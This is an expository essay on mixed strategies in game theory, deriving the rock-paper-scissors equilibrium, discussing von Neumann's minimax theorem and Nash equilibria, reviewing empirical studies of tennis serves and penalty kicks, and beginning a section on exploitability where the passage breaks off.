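# Equilibrium play and winning play: random choice in rock-paper-scissors and Battleship tournaments

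## Rock-paper-scissors and its equilibrium

Rock-paper-scissors is a hand game in which two players, on an agreed count, simultaneously show rock (a fist), paper (a flat hand) or scissors (two fingers). Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, paper beats rock, and identical shapes tie. Most people use the game like a coin toss, to settle who goes first or who does the washing-up. It is also a standard example in game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies situations where each participant's result depends on what the others do.

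According to game theory, a rock-paper-scissors player should choose each move with probability one third, independently in every round. A few lines of arithmetic show that this player cannot lose on average to any opponent, but in a tournament with weak entrants will finish behind programs that exploit them.

### Payoffs and strategies

A round is one play of the game, and a match is a series of rounds between the same two players. Score a win as +1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1. A table of one player's scores for every combination of throws is a payoff matrix. The standard one for rock-paper-scissors, as in the University of Alberta's *rock paper scissors*, a page of course notes, looks like this:

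| | against rock | against paper | against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Each entry is the score of the player who picks the row. The other player's score is the same number with the sign reversed, so one table shows both players' scores. A game in which one player's gain is always the other's loss is called a zero-sum game.

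A pure strategy is a complete plan of play that involves no chance. A single round has only three: rock, paper and scissors. A match has enormously many, because each throw can depend on all the earlier throws by both players. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951), by the mathematician John Nash, defines it as a list of non-negative numbers, one for each pure strategy, that add up to 1. The numbers need not be equal, so a player who throws rock half the time and paper the other half has a mixed strategy. A pure strategy is the special case in which one of the numbers is 1.

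The expected payoff of a mixed strategy is its average score, with each outcome weighted by its probability. In an example from the University of Alberta notes, Alice throws rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2. If her opponent Bob throws rock, Alice wins with probability 0.3 and loses with probability 0.2, so she expects 0.1 points. She expects 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 points against scissors and 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 against paper. If Bob knew her frequencies, he would throw paper every time.

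Paper is then Bob's best response to Alice, meaning a strategy that earns the highest expected payoff against a given opponent strategy. Best responses among the pure strategies form a circle: paper is the best response to rock, scissors to paper, and rock to scissors. The same notes include a three-round match that shows how people get caught in this circle. Bob opens with rock, which Alice expects, and she beats it with paper. He then throws scissors, thinking that she may throw paper again, and in the third round he throws rock, thinking that she may throw scissors. Alice predicts him correctly both times, answers with rock and then paper, and wins all three rounds. If Bob works out what she is doing, he can exploit her predictions, and she can then adjust. For any pair of pure strategies, at least one player would do better by switching.

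### Deriving the equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each a best response to the other. No pair of pure strategies meets this condition in rock-paper-scissors, so any equilibrium must involve mixed strategies.

Suppose an opponent throws rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*. Rock wins against scissors and loses to paper, so rock earns *s* − *p* on average. By the same reasoning paper earns *r* − *s*, and scissors earns *p* − *r*. (With Alice's frequencies these come to −0.1, +0.3 and −0.2, which are Bob's side of the figures above.) Add the three together and everything cancels:

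(*s* − *p*) + (*r* − *s*) + (*p* − *r*) = 0

If three numbers add up to zero and none of them is positive, all three must be zero. Here that means *s* = *p*, *r* = *s* and *p* = *r*, and since the probabilities add up to one, each is 1/3. Against any other mix, at least one throw earns a positive payoff.

The profit from exploiting a bias may be tiny. Against someone who throws rock 34 percent of the time and paper and scissors 33 percent each, the best response is to play paper every round, which earns a hundredth of a point per round on average. A larger bias toward rock would increase the profit but not change the best response.

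If both players choose each throw with probability 1/3, every throw has an expected payoff of 0. Neither player can improve by changing strategy, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. To prove that there is no other, we start with any equilibrium, without assuming that the two players use the same strategy.

1. Either player could switch to equal thirds and would then expect exactly 0. Since nobody at an equilibrium can gain by switching, each player must already be getting at least 0.
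2. The two payoffs add up to zero, so each player is getting exactly 0.
3. No throw, therefore, earns either player more than 0 against the other's mix. As the cancellation above showed, that happens only when the other's mix is equal thirds.

So the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each action with probability 1/3. MathWorld's *Rock-Paper-Scissors* also states, without proof, that the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, that it has this single equilibrium in mixed strategies, and that its value is 0. The value of a two-player zero-sum game is the expected payoff that a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does.

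The same argument applies to a match. Suppose a player slightly favours rock after a particular sequence of earlier throws. An opponent could choose each throw with probability one third until that sequence comes up, throw paper once, and then return to equal probabilities. The opponent would gain slightly, on average, from that one round. To guarantee an average score of 0 over a match, a player must therefore choose each throw with probability one third after every sequence of earlier throws that can arise.

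### What uniform play secures and what it gives up

Uniform play means choosing each option with equal probability, independently each time. Against an opponent with frequencies *r*, *p* and *s*, its expected payoff is one third of the sum that cancelled above, so it is 0 against every opponent.

Against an opponent who always throws rock, uniform play wins, on average, a third of the rounds, ties a third and loses a third. Over a thousand rounds its expected total is 0, while always throwing paper would score 1,000 points. Ganzfried and Sun (2016), in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, argue that a player should sometimes leave the equilibrium, even in a two-player zero-sum game. In their example, the opponent has played rock in each of the first thousand rounds, so the player should throw paper more often than the equilibrium's one third of the time. This gains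 points if the pattern continues, but the player gives up the equilibrium's guarantee of at least breaking even on average.

The guarantee also applies only to the average result. A uniform player is equally likely to win, tie or lose each round, whatever the opponent throws. Over a thousand rounds, the total score has a standard deviation of about 26 points, so a uniform player will quite often finish a match twenty or thirty points up or down by luck alone.

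No strategy guarantees Alice more than 0, because Bob can play each move a third of the time, and no strategy averages more than 0 against that. Alice can guarantee 0 by playing the same way, so 0 is the most she can count on, as the University of Alberta notes show. Any other mix guarantees less. Alice's mix of 0.5 rock, 0.3 paper and 0.2 scissors loses an average of 0.3 points a round to an opponent who always throws paper. Game theorists call the size of that shortfall the strategy's exploitability.

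In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern chose rock-paper-scissors, which they called "Stone, Paper, Scissors", because it isolates one difficulty. No throw is better in itself than the others, so all that matters is "to guess correctly what the adversary is going to do" (quoted in Sakai, 2022, *The Games of Matching Pennies and of Stone, Paper, Scissors*). They doubted that anyone could describe such guessing without assumptions about the players' intellect. A player who chooses each throw with equal probability avoids the difficulty, because that player does not need to guess and the opponent gains nothing by guessing.

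Sakai is sceptical of the whole approach. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that players put safety first, which Sakai finds debatable. Sakai also holds that a mixed solution is meaningful in practice only when the players can repeat the game many times and are equally intelligent and equally good at outguessing each other. The point about safety is fair, since a player who insists on a guarantee gives up a thousand points against the opponent who always plays rock. The point about repetition also has some force, because an average means little to somebody who plays once for high stakes. But the requirement of equal intelligence seems mistaken, at least for the guarantee. The cancellation works for any *r*, *p* and *s*, however the opponent arrived at them, so the guarantee is, if anything, worth most to the weaker player.

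### Indifference

In Nash's 1951 paper, a player at equilibrium gives positive probability only to pure strategies that are optimal against what the others are doing. If one throw earned less than another, the player would do better to drop it. A player who mixes all three throws at equilibrium must therefore expect the same payoff from each, which is why mixing them makes sense.

In rock-paper-scissors, the condition is *s* − *p* = *r* − *s* = *p* − *r*, where the letters stand for the *opponent's* frequencies, and it again gives equal thirds. Alice is willing to mix only if Bob plays with the right probabilities, and vice versa. The same holds in other games. When a player mixes at equilibrium, their probabilities leave the opponent indifferent between the moves they mix.

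So when Alice plays uniformly, every strategy Bob could adopt is a best response. He can always throw rock, repeat a fixed cycle, copy her last throw or play uniformly himself, and his expected score is 0 in each case. He therefore has no incentive to play uniformly. Suppose he always throws rock. The pair of strategies is then not an equilibrium, because Alice could win a point every round by switching to paper. Bob's strategy is still a best response to hers, and he loses nothing by it unless she makes that switch.

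Sorin (2022), in *Value and Equilibrium*, makes the general point that something like a *unique* best reply would be needed to compel equilibrium play. Rock-paper-scissors is about as far from that as a game can be, because every strategy has the same expected score against a uniform player. A sophisticated program does no better against one, on average, than a program that always throws rock. Differences in the entrants' expected scores therefore come entirely from the matches they play against each other.

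### Von Neumann's minimax theorem

The reasoning so far relied on the symmetry of rock-paper-scissors, but von Neumann (1928) proved in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the Theory of Parlour Games") that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value in the same sense. This was his first paper on the subject, and his next came sixteen years later, according to the history *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*.

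The theorem compares two situations. Let *f*(*x*, *y*) be the row player's expected payoff when the row player uses strategy *x* and the column player uses strategy *y*. If the row player has to announce *x* first, the column player will pick the *y* that minimizes *f*, so the row player should choose the *x* that makes this minimum as large as possible. The resulting payoff is called the maximin. If the column player has to announce *y* first, the row player will pick the *x* that maximizes *f*, so the column player should choose the *y* that makes this maximum as small as possible. The resulting payoff is called the minimax. Having to announce first can never help a player, so the maximin is never greater than the minimax.

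With pure strategies there may be a wide gap between them. In rock-paper-scissors the maximin is −1 and the minimax is +1, as Sakai works out from the matrix: whoever names a throw in advance loses the round. Von Neumann's result is that once both players may use mixed strategies, the gap always closes:

max over *x* of min over *y* of *f*(*x*, *y*)  =  min over *y* of max over *x* of *f*(*x*, *y*)  =  *v*

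The common number *v* is the value of the game. A player who announces a strategy now reveals only the probabilities, and chance still settles the actual throw. A rock-paper-scissors player can therefore publish the formula "one third each" before the match without giving the opponent an advantage. Karlin and Peres (2015) state the theorem in these terms in *Game Theory, Alive*, writing that even when each player knows the other's strategy, one can guarantee an expected gain of at least a certain amount and the other can guarantee an expected loss of no more than that amount.

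Sorin, who cites a 1921 note by the French mathematician Émile Borel for the equation, also gives an equivalent form that is perhaps more surprising. For any number *a*, if every strategy of the opponent has some reply that earns at least *a*, then there is a single strategy that earns at least *a* against all of them. The reply may depend on the opponent's strategy, so a player would need to know that strategy in advance, but the single strategy works without this knowledge. In rock-paper-scissors, a well-informed player can earn 1 against constant rock and 0.3 against Alice, but only 0 against uniform play. So 0 is the largest *a* that a well-informed player can reach against everybody, and a player with no information can reach it too.

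The theorem does not show how much more than *v* a player could earn against a particular weak opponent, because both sides of the equation describe play against an opponent who makes no mistakes.

### Nash's equilibrium points

Von Neumann's theorem covers two players whose interests are directly opposed. Nash dropped both restrictions. The two-page note *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950) starts from lists of strategies, one strategy for each player. One list counters another if each player's strategy in the countering list earns the most that the player can get against the others' strategies in the countered one. A list that counters itself is an equilibrium point. The 1951 paper has the same idea as a formula. For every player *i*,

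*p*ᵢ(*S*)  =  max over all *r*ᵢ of *p*ᵢ(*S*; *r*ᵢ)

where *S* is the list of everybody's strategies, *p*ᵢ is the payoff to player *i*, and (*S*; *r*ᵢ) is the same list with player *i*'s strategy replaced by *r*ᵢ. In words, no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

Nash proved that every finite game has at least one such point, provided that players may mix. Rock-paper-scissors can illustrate his 1951 proof. Suppose both players use Alice's frequencies of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Because their frequencies are identical, each earns 0 on average. Paper would earn 0.3, and the other two throws would earn less than 0. Nash's transformation increases the weight of each pure strategy by whatever it would earn above the current payoff, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. Paper's weight rises from 0.3 to 0.6, which brings the total to 1.3, and after rescaling the mix is roughly 0.38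 rock, 0.46 paper and 0.15 scissors. The transformation leaves the players' strategies unchanged exactly when no pure strategy would earn more than the current payoff, which means they are at an equilibrium. A theorem of L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees that a continuous transformation of this kind leaves at least one point unchanged. In rock-paper-scissors, that point is equal thirds for both players.

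Nash observed that for two-player zero-sum games, the existence of an equilibrium point is equivalent to von Neumann's theorem, and any two equilibrium points give the players the same expected payoffs. The 1951 paper adds that the equilibrium points are exactly the pairs of "good" strategies, one for each player, where a good strategy guarantees that player the value of the game. A player can therefore pick any equilibrium strategy without wondering which equilibrium the opponent has in mind.

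### Where the guarantee stops

Outside two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium is still a situation that no player can improve on alone. The floor under the payoff may be gone. Sorin shows this with a small game due to Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, the game theorists who wrote *Some thoughts on the minimax principle* (1972). Each cell gives the row player's payoff first and the column player's second:

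| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The two players' payoffs add up to 2 in one cell and 1 in the others, so one player's gain is not simply the other's loss. The game has only one equilibrium, which follows from the indifference condition. The row player chooses Top and Bottom with probability 1/2 each, and the column player chooses Left with probability 1/3 and Right with probability 2/3. The row player's expected payoff is 2/3 and the column player's is 1/2.

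If the row player keeps the equilibrium strategy while the column player switches to Right every time, the column player still expects 1/2, but the row player's expected payoff drops from 2/3 to 1/2. The row player could have guaranteed 2/3 by choosing Top with probability 1/3 and Bottom with probability 2/3, which yields 1/3 × 2 against Left and 2/3 × 1 against Right. Similarly, the column player's equilibrium strategy can yield as little as 1/3, if the row player always chooses Bottom, while an even split between Left and Right guarantees 1/2. These safe strategies guarantee each player the equilibrium payoff whatever the other does, and Sorin sees no strong argument for the equilibrium strategies when the players meet only once.

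An equilibrium mix leaves the opponent indifferent among several strategies. This is harmless in rock-paper-scissors because the game is zero-sum, so any switch that leaves the opponent's payoff unchanged also leaves the player's own payoff unchanged. The Aumann–Maschler game is not zero-sum, so the column player can switch to Right, out of malice or for no reason, and lower the row player's payoff.

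A game may also have several equilibria, and players can do badly if they follow different ones. In one example from the 1951 paper, two players each choose one of two options. Both receive 1 if they choose the same option and lose 10 if they do not. Both choosing the first option is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing the second. If one player follows the first equilibrium and the other follows the second, each is using an equilibrium strategy but loses 10.

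With three players, the trouble appears even when the payoffs always add up to zero. Suppose three people each choose heads or tails. If all three match, everyone scores 0. If one differs from the other two, that player loses 2 points and the others gain 1 each. It is an equilibrium for everyone to play uniformly, and each player then expects 0. It is also an equilibrium for all three to choose heads, since anyone who switched to tails would lose 2 points. But if one player plays uniformly while the other two always choose heads, the uniform player loses 2 points half the time and scores 0 otherwise, an average loss of 1 point a round. This can happen without the two opponents conspiring, if they arrive at the same habit independently. The uniform player has no safer choice, because any other mix would lose more on average either against two opponents who both chose heads or against two who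 both chose tails.

Ganzfried and Sun note that with more than two players, or with payoffs that do not sum to zero, an equilibrium strategy has no performance guarantee if the opponents follow a different equilibrium or none. It can still do well, and they mention a three-player poker program that played strongly using an equilibrium-finding method with no theoretical guarantee for three players. That result is evidence only about one game and the opponents the program met, whereas a uniform player's expected wins and losses in rock-paper-scissors cancel against any opponent. Tournaments raise the same difficulty because, even if each match is two-player and zero-sum, the contest for first place involves every entrant.

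## Mixed strategies, equal chances and unpredictable sequences

People often advise playing randomly to avoid losing at rock-paper-scissors. That can mean giving every throw the same chance, choosing each throw independently of the earlier ones, or keeping the opponent from predicting the next throw. A player who randomizes uniformly normally does all three, but a player can do one without the others.

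### When equal chances are the wrong chances

Suppose that a win with rock pays 2 points instead of 1, and costs the loser 2 points. Everything else stays the same:

| | against rock | against paper | against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **rock** | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| **paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **scissors** | −2 | +1 | 0 |

Against an opponent with frequencies *r*, *p* and *s*, rock now earns 2*s* − *p* on average, paper earns *r* − *s*, and scissors earns *p* − 2*r*. In the ordinary game the three payoffs added up to zero. Here they do so once paper counts double:

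(2*s* − *p*) + 2(*r* − *s*) + (*p* − 2*r*) = 0

So if no throw earns a positive payoff, all three must earn zero, which means *r* = *s* and *p* = 2*s*. The probabilities are then 1/4 for rock, 1/2 for paper and 1/4 for scissors. By the same argument as in the ordinary game, this is the only equilibrium mix, and the value of the game is still 0.

A player who keeps to equal thirds now loses points on average to an opponent who always throws rock. The player ties a third of the time, wins 1 point a third of the time and loses 2 points a third of the time, an average loss of 1/3 of a point per round. Over a thousand rounds that comes to about 333 points, even though both players win about the same number of rounds. The equilibrium player breaks even against constant rock, because on average each round the half point won with paper cancels the half point lost with scissors.

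A bigger prize for rock makes rock less common at equilibrium, down from 1/3 to 1/4, because a player's equilibrium probabilities have to leave the opponent indifferent between the three throws. The player has to throw paper more often to stop the opponent from profiting with rock, and has to throw enough rock to stop the opponent from profiting with scissors against that extra paper. Since scissors now loses 2 points to rock, throwing rock a quarter of the time is enough. Unequal chances are common in other games too, including in the placing of ships in Battleship.

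### Frequencies and independence

A player who repeats rock, paper, scissors in that order makes each throw a third of the time, so a tally of the throws would match equilibrium play in the ordinary game. But an opponent who notices the pattern can answer with paper, scissors, rock and win every round from then on.

The equilibrium probabilities have to hold in every round, whatever the players chose earlier, and not just in the totals. Statisticians call a sequence of choices serially independent if knowing the earlier choices does not help predict the next one.

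Patterns weaker than a rotation also lose points. Suppose a player repeats the previous throw with probability *q* and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. In the long run this player still uses each throw a third of the time. After a rock, however, the opponent can throw scissors, which beats paper with probability (1 − *q*)/2 and loses to rock with probability *q*. The opponent then gains an average of (1 − 3*q*)/2 points per round, which is half a point against a player who never repeats a throw and an eighth of a point against one who repeats a quarter of the time. The gain is zero only when *q* = 1/3.

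Trying too hard to keep the totals equal creates a similar problem. If a player decides to throw each shape exactly 100 times in a 300-round match, an opponent who keeps count will know the last throw for certain. A player who chose uniformly and independently would end with exactly equal totals in only about one in 360 such matches.

Even a serially independent sequence may be predictable. Suppose Alice always copies Bob's previous throw, and Bob chooses his throws uniformly at random for a while. Alice then plays rock, paper and scissors about equally often, and her throws are independent of each other, so they would pass any statistical test of her sequence alone. But Bob knows what she will throw next. To be unpredictable, Alice's choices must also be independent of Bob's earlier throws and of who won earlier rounds.

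### What the opponent knows

Most computer programs get their random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, a fixed arithmetic rule that keeps updating a hidden number, called the state, and calculates each output from it. The outputs may have the right frequencies and show no visible pattern, but anyone who knows the rule and the current state can calculate every later output.

In September 1999, the computer scientist Darse Billings was organising a contest for rock-paper-scissors programs at the University of Alberta. In the Usenet thread *RoShamBo Programming Competition*, Billings (1999) announced an unofficial winner, Tim Dierks's program Nostradamus. It reverse-engineered random(), the standard function that supplied the random numbers, and scored 100 percent against the uniform player, which Billings called "Random (Optimal)". Earlier that day, Billings had written that cracking random()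 was "not in the spirit of the competition". Billings congratulated Dierks but kept Nostradamus out of the official event and warned that the organisers might replace random() with another generator.

*When Random Isn't* shows how such an attack can work on a common generator with a 32-bit state. Each output exposes part of the state. A short calculation narrows the hidden remainder to eight candidates, and further outputs rule out all but one. In rock-paper-scissors an observer sees only the throw, not the number behind it, so the attack would need more observations, at least twenty throws for a state of that size. That is still a small part of a thousand-round match.

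The proof that uniform play breaks even assumes that the opponent chooses without any information about the current throw. The proof did not apply against Nostradamus because, given what Nostradamus could work out, one throw had probability 1 and the others had probability 0. The uniform player's throws were still as evenly distributed as they had been against other opponents.

Conversely, a sequence can be fixed in advance and still be safe. Alice could roll a die a thousand times the night before, write down the results and follow her list during the match. Unless Bob sees the list, he can do no better than against a player who rolls the die on the spot. In the thread that Billings started, one contributor recommended using a digital watch to make random choices, and another preferred a single die. The watch works as long as the opponent cannot read the same digits.

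### Tennis serves

Without a die or a watch, people have to produce unpredictable choices in their heads, and experiments suggest that they do it badly. Professional athletes might do better, since they have years of practice and a lot of money at stake.

Walker and Wooders (2001), in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, tested this on tennis. In their model, the server aims to the receiver's left or right while the receiver guesses which side to cover. One player or the other must win the point, so their interests are directly opposed. The paper illustrates the game with invented but realistic chances that the server wins the point:

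| | receiver covers left | receiver covers right |
|---|---|---|
| **serve to the left** | 58% | 79% |
| **serve to the right** | 73% | 49% |

At equilibrium, the receiver covers the left two thirds of the time, and the server serves left with probability 8/15 and wins 65 percent of points in either direction. If the receiver covered both sides equally, serves to the left would win 68.5 percent of points and serves to the right only 61 percent, so the server could win more points by always serving left.

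In equilibrium, the server's success rate should be the same in both directions, and the order of the serves should be serially independent. Unequal success rates would point to a mistake by the receiver, whose choices determine how well each serve does, while serial dependence would point to a mistake by the server.

Walker and Wooders used videotapes of ten long tennis matches between top male players, nearly all finals of major tournaments. They sorted the first serves in each match into four groups, by who was serving and from which side of the court, because the chances of winning may differ between groups. This gave 40 data sets, with 3,026 first serves in all.

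The success rates fitted the theory well. Servers won 64 percent of points after serving to the left and 65 percent after serving to the right. The gap was statistically significant at the 5 percent level in only one of the 40 sets, and chance alone would produce about two. The rates could be similar even when a player served much more often to one side. In a 1974 Wimbledon match against Ken Rosewall, Stan Smith served 66 times to the left and 10 times to the right from one side of the court, and won 68 and 70 percent of the points respectively.

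The order of the serves did not fit the theory, because players switched sides more often than chance would produce. Walker and Wooders counted runs, which are unbroken series of serves in the same direction (left, left, right, left has three), and found too many overall. If each serve's direction were independent of the earlier ones, the 40 sets of data together would depart this far from independence only about once in a thousand times.

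For comparison, the paper applied the same tests to an experiment by Barry O'Neill (1987), in which 50 people in 25 fixed pairs played a card game 105 times for five cents a round. In equilibrium, each player chooses the joker with probability 0.4 and each of three number cards with probability 0.2. The success rates of the joker and the number cards differed significantly for 10 of the 50 players. Fifteen players failed the test of serial independence, 13 of them because they switched too often. The tennis players came much closer to equilibrium in both tests.

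Ten matches is a small sample, though. By the paper's calculation, if every receiver in the example covered each side half the time instead of covering one side the correct two thirds of the time, the combined test would have only a 58 percent chance of detecting the mistake. Players could therefore have made fairly large errors even though their success rates appeared equal.

Hsu, Huang and Tang's (2007) comment on the study used 27 matches played by men, women and juniors. Taken together, the 108 sets of data contradicted neither prediction. Only five sets violated serial independence at the 5 percent level, about what chance would produce. But *Equilibrium or Simple Rule at Wimbledon?*, which also collected men's, women's and junior matches, found the evidence mixed even though its data passed all of Walker and Wooders's tests. It argues that the test of success rates may be too weak,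 and that players' choices may depend on their past serves or on how well those serves went. A count of runs could miss some of these patterns, as it would miss Alice copying Bob.

In *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) used far more data, with 465,262 serves from 3,172 professional matches between 2005 and 2009, supplied by the Hawk-Eye ball-tracking system. They devised a new test because the old one can reject a true hypothesis when there are thousands of short data sets. The new test has a random component, so they ran it 10,000 times on the same data.

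For men's first serves, the test rejected equal success rates in just one of the 10,000 runs, which strongly supports the theory because the sample contained 226,298 first serves. For women's first serves, the test rejected equal success rates in about 45 percent of the runs. The difference came from the receivers. Success rates were consistent with equilibrium against the better-ranked half of women receivers, but clearly not against the rest. The authors suspect that slower serves in the women's game let a player with a good all-round game succeed despite weak decisions when receiving.

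Both men and women failed the test of serial independence by a wide margin. According to the study's estimates, a man who serves equally often to each side and has just served to the right will serve there again with probability 0.42, and a woman with probability 0.34. Higher-ranked men had less of this habit of switching sides too often. Because the study has so much more data, it largely settles the disagreement about whether professionals switch too often. The earlier study by Hsu and colleagues was probably too small to detect a habit of this size.

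The habit may last because it gives the receiver little advantage on each point. In Walker and Wooders's example, if the server's chance of going left rises eight percentage points above equilibrium, a receiver who always covers the left gains only 1.2 percentage points. To exploit the habit, a receiver would first have to notice it while returning very fast serves.

Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, dispute even the equal success rates. They used point-by-point records compiled by volunteers, counted serves at the receiver's body as a third option, and modelled a whole service game, the series of points in which one player serves. For most of the elite servers they studied, including Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic, they rejected the hypothesis that all serve directions gave the same chance of winning the game. They also calculated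 each server's best response, which they estimated would raise Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71 to 91.5 percent.

Small advantages on single points add up in tennis. If a server's chance of winning each point rises from 50 to 55 percent, the chance of winning the service game rises to 62.3 percent. However, the estimate for Nadal assumes that Djokovic would not adjust. The study does not recommend these strategies, because they involve no chance and a receiver would eventually learn them. It also calculates mixed strategies that would be harder to detect, and these still improved the servers' results significantly. The study is good evidence that top players miss opportunities, but it does not reliably show how much they could gain over many matches against the same opponent.

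Its model also raises a problem for the usual test of serial independence. A server may find it easier to hit the same spot again, or a receiver may find it easier to return a serve that lands where the previous one did, an effect the paper calls muscle memory. If this changes the chances of winning from one serve to the next, the equilibrium probabilities change too, and serial correlation does not prove that anyone has made a mistake. This problem does not arise in rock-paper-scissors, because an earlier throw does not affect the payoffs of the next one.

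### Penalty kicks and other sports

A penalty kick in soccer is closer to rock-paper-scissors, since the goalkeeper usually has to choose a side before seeing where the ball is going. Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose (2002) studied 459 penalties from three years of the top French and Italian leagues, classifying choices as left, centre or right. As Gauriot and colleagues explain, most kickers take few penalties and rarely face the same goalkeeper twice, so the 2002 study concentrated on predictions that hold when different players' kicks are pooled. The data confirmed one such prediction, that kickers choose the centre more often than goalkeepers do. Among 27 kickers with at least five penalties, success rates differed by direction at the 10 percent level for five, compared with the 2.7 expected by chance.

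Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, used data on 1,417 penalties and focused on 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers who had each taken part in at least 30. Scoring rates to the left and right differed significantly for only two of the kickers. Unlike the tennis players, these professionals also passed the test of serial independence. This may be partly because penalties are infrequent. A kicker with 30 penalties in five years takes one about every two months, and probably feels less need to alternate than a server who hit the last ball a minute ago.

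Gauriot and colleagues object that the analysis pools all the goalkeepers a kicker faced, as if they were the same. *Heterogeneity in Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* tested whether this matters, using soccer players who repeatedly faced the same opponents. Most behaved as the theory predicts, but treating different opponents as identical produced false evidence against it. Pooling is therefore a reason to be careful with studies that reject equilibrium in penalty kicks, but it is a weaker explanation for Palacios-Huerta's result in favour of equilibrium.

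Evidence from other sports is less favourable. In *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, Kovash and Levitt examined more than three million baseball pitches and 125,000 run-or-pass decisions in American football. Pitchers threw too many fastballs, football teams passed too seldom, and both switched too often between their options. By a rough calculation, correcting these errors could win a baseball team up to two more games a year and a football team more than half a game a season. Expertise evidently helps people get close to the right frequencies in some games, but it is less reliable at removing patterns from the order of their choices.

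### What a mixed strategy describes

Tennis players do not choose where to serve by rolling dice, so it is not obvious what it means to say that they use a mixed strategy. Game theorists have proposed several interpretations.

The most literal interpretation of a mixed strategy is that players choose probabilities and then let a random device decide. The economist Ariel Rubinstein, in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory* (1991), objects that people rarely make decisions this way and usually want a reason for what they do. The indifference condition strengthens the objection, because if Alice expects Bob to play uniformly, she gains nothing by rolling a die instead of throwing rock.

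In a zero-sum game such as rock-paper-scissors, Alice has a good reason to choose her throw with a die, even if she has no reason to prefer the throw it gives her. Her expectation about Bob may be wrong, and playing each throw with a probability of one third protects her whatever he does. Tax authorities audit some returns at random for much the same reason, since a known rule would tell people what they could get away with. But this argument does not apply to every game. In the Aumann–Maschler game, which is not zero-sum, the equilibrium probabilities differ from the ones that protect a player.

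Another answer is that a mixed strategy describes the opponent's uncertainty. Alice may have decided on rock, but Bob does not know this and considers the three throws equally likely. Robert Aumann defended this reading in 1987, and it fits the case of Alice's secret list well. It does not require players to randomise, so there is no need to explain why an indifferent player would choose exactly the right probabilities.

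Rubinstein objects that an equilibrium of this kind no longer predicts what anybody will do. It describes what Bob believes about Alice, and it is consistent with any action that is a best response to her own beliefs, which in rock-paper-scissors means any throw. This seems correct for a single round, where losing the prediction perhaps matters little. In a long match, the interpretation has more content because Bob can compare his beliefs with Alice's record. If she threw rock 60 percent of the time, he would have no good reason to keep believing that she chooses each throw with equal probability.

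The probabilities may also describe a population. In his 1950 doctoral thesis, Nash suggested a "mass-action" interpretation, in which many people play the game and the mixed strategy gives the proportion who use each pure strategy. If a third of people always throw rock, a third always throw paper and a third always throw scissors, then a stranger chosen at random is as hard to predict as someone who chooses uniformly at random. This works for one round between strangers but not for a thousand-round match, where a few throws would reveal which one the opponent always makes. It also can't explain the tennis results, which come from the same two people playing each other for hours.

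In *Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs* (1973), John Harsanyi found a way to give players a definite reason for every choice, an idea now known as purification. Suppose that before each round every player feels a small private liking for each throw, worth at most a hundredth of a point, and that the likings vary independently and follow the same distribution for all three throws. Each player throws their favourite of the moment. Each throw is equally likely to be the favourite, so the opponent faces the equilibrium mix of one third each, although nobody is deliberately randomizing. The three throws then have equal expected scores, so even a tiny liking gives the player a strict reason to prefer one of them.

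The method also works when the equilibrium chances are unequal. In the game where rock wins 2 points, the likings alone would make paper the favourite only a third of the time. At equilibrium, the players' frequencies for rock, paper and scissors differ just enough from 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 to give paper a slight advantage, so players choose it about half the time. As the likings shrink toward zero, the frequencies approach 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Harsanyi proved that mixed equilibria can be approached in this way in almost all finite games.

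Rubinstein was not satisfied with explanations that rely on hidden influences. If an influence matters to the decision, the description of the game should include it, and if it does not affect the payoffs, it is strange for a deliberate choice to depend on it. Harsanyi's version partly escapes this objection because the players' likings do affect their payoffs slightly. But anyone who uses it to explain a particular game should still be able to say what these influences might be.

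In tennis, Harsanyi's likings could plausibly come from a sore shoulder or a serve that feels good that day. Anderson and colleagues include temporary influences of this kind, alongside muscle memory, in their models of how servers choose. But a sore shoulder lasts for more than one point, and the likings produce an independent sequence only if they change afresh each time. If a rock-paper-scissors player prefers rock all afternoon, opponents will soon play paper more often.

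## Exploitability and how it is measured

A rock-paper-scissors player who prefers rock all afternoon loses points only to opponents who respond with more paper. Exploitability measures how much such a preference could cost against the opponent best placed to punish it. It is the value of the game minus the strategy's expected payoff against its best response:

exploitability of *x*  =  *v*  −  min over *y* of *f*(*x*, *y*)

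*f*(*x*, *y*) is again the expected payoff of strategy *x* against strategy *y*, and *v* is the value of the game for the player who uses *x*. No strategy can guarantee more than *v*, so exploitability is never negative. It is zero exactly when the strategy guarantees *v*.

The formula must include the value because some games favour one side. In a small version of Dark Hex, two players take turns placing stones that the other cannot see, and each tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) gives the game's value as 1 for the player who moves first, so that player can win every time. A second player who loses every game has an exploitability of 0, because nobody in that seat could guarantee anything better. In rock-paper-scissors the value is 0, so a strategy's exploitability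 is what the best response to it earns.

### Fixed frequencies in rock-paper-scissors

Against a player with fixed frequencies *r*, *p* and *s*, paper earns *r* − *s* on average, scissors *p* − *r* and rock *s* − *p*. The best response is whichever throw earns the most, so the player's exploitability per round is

max(*r* − *s*, *p* − *r*, *s* − *p*)

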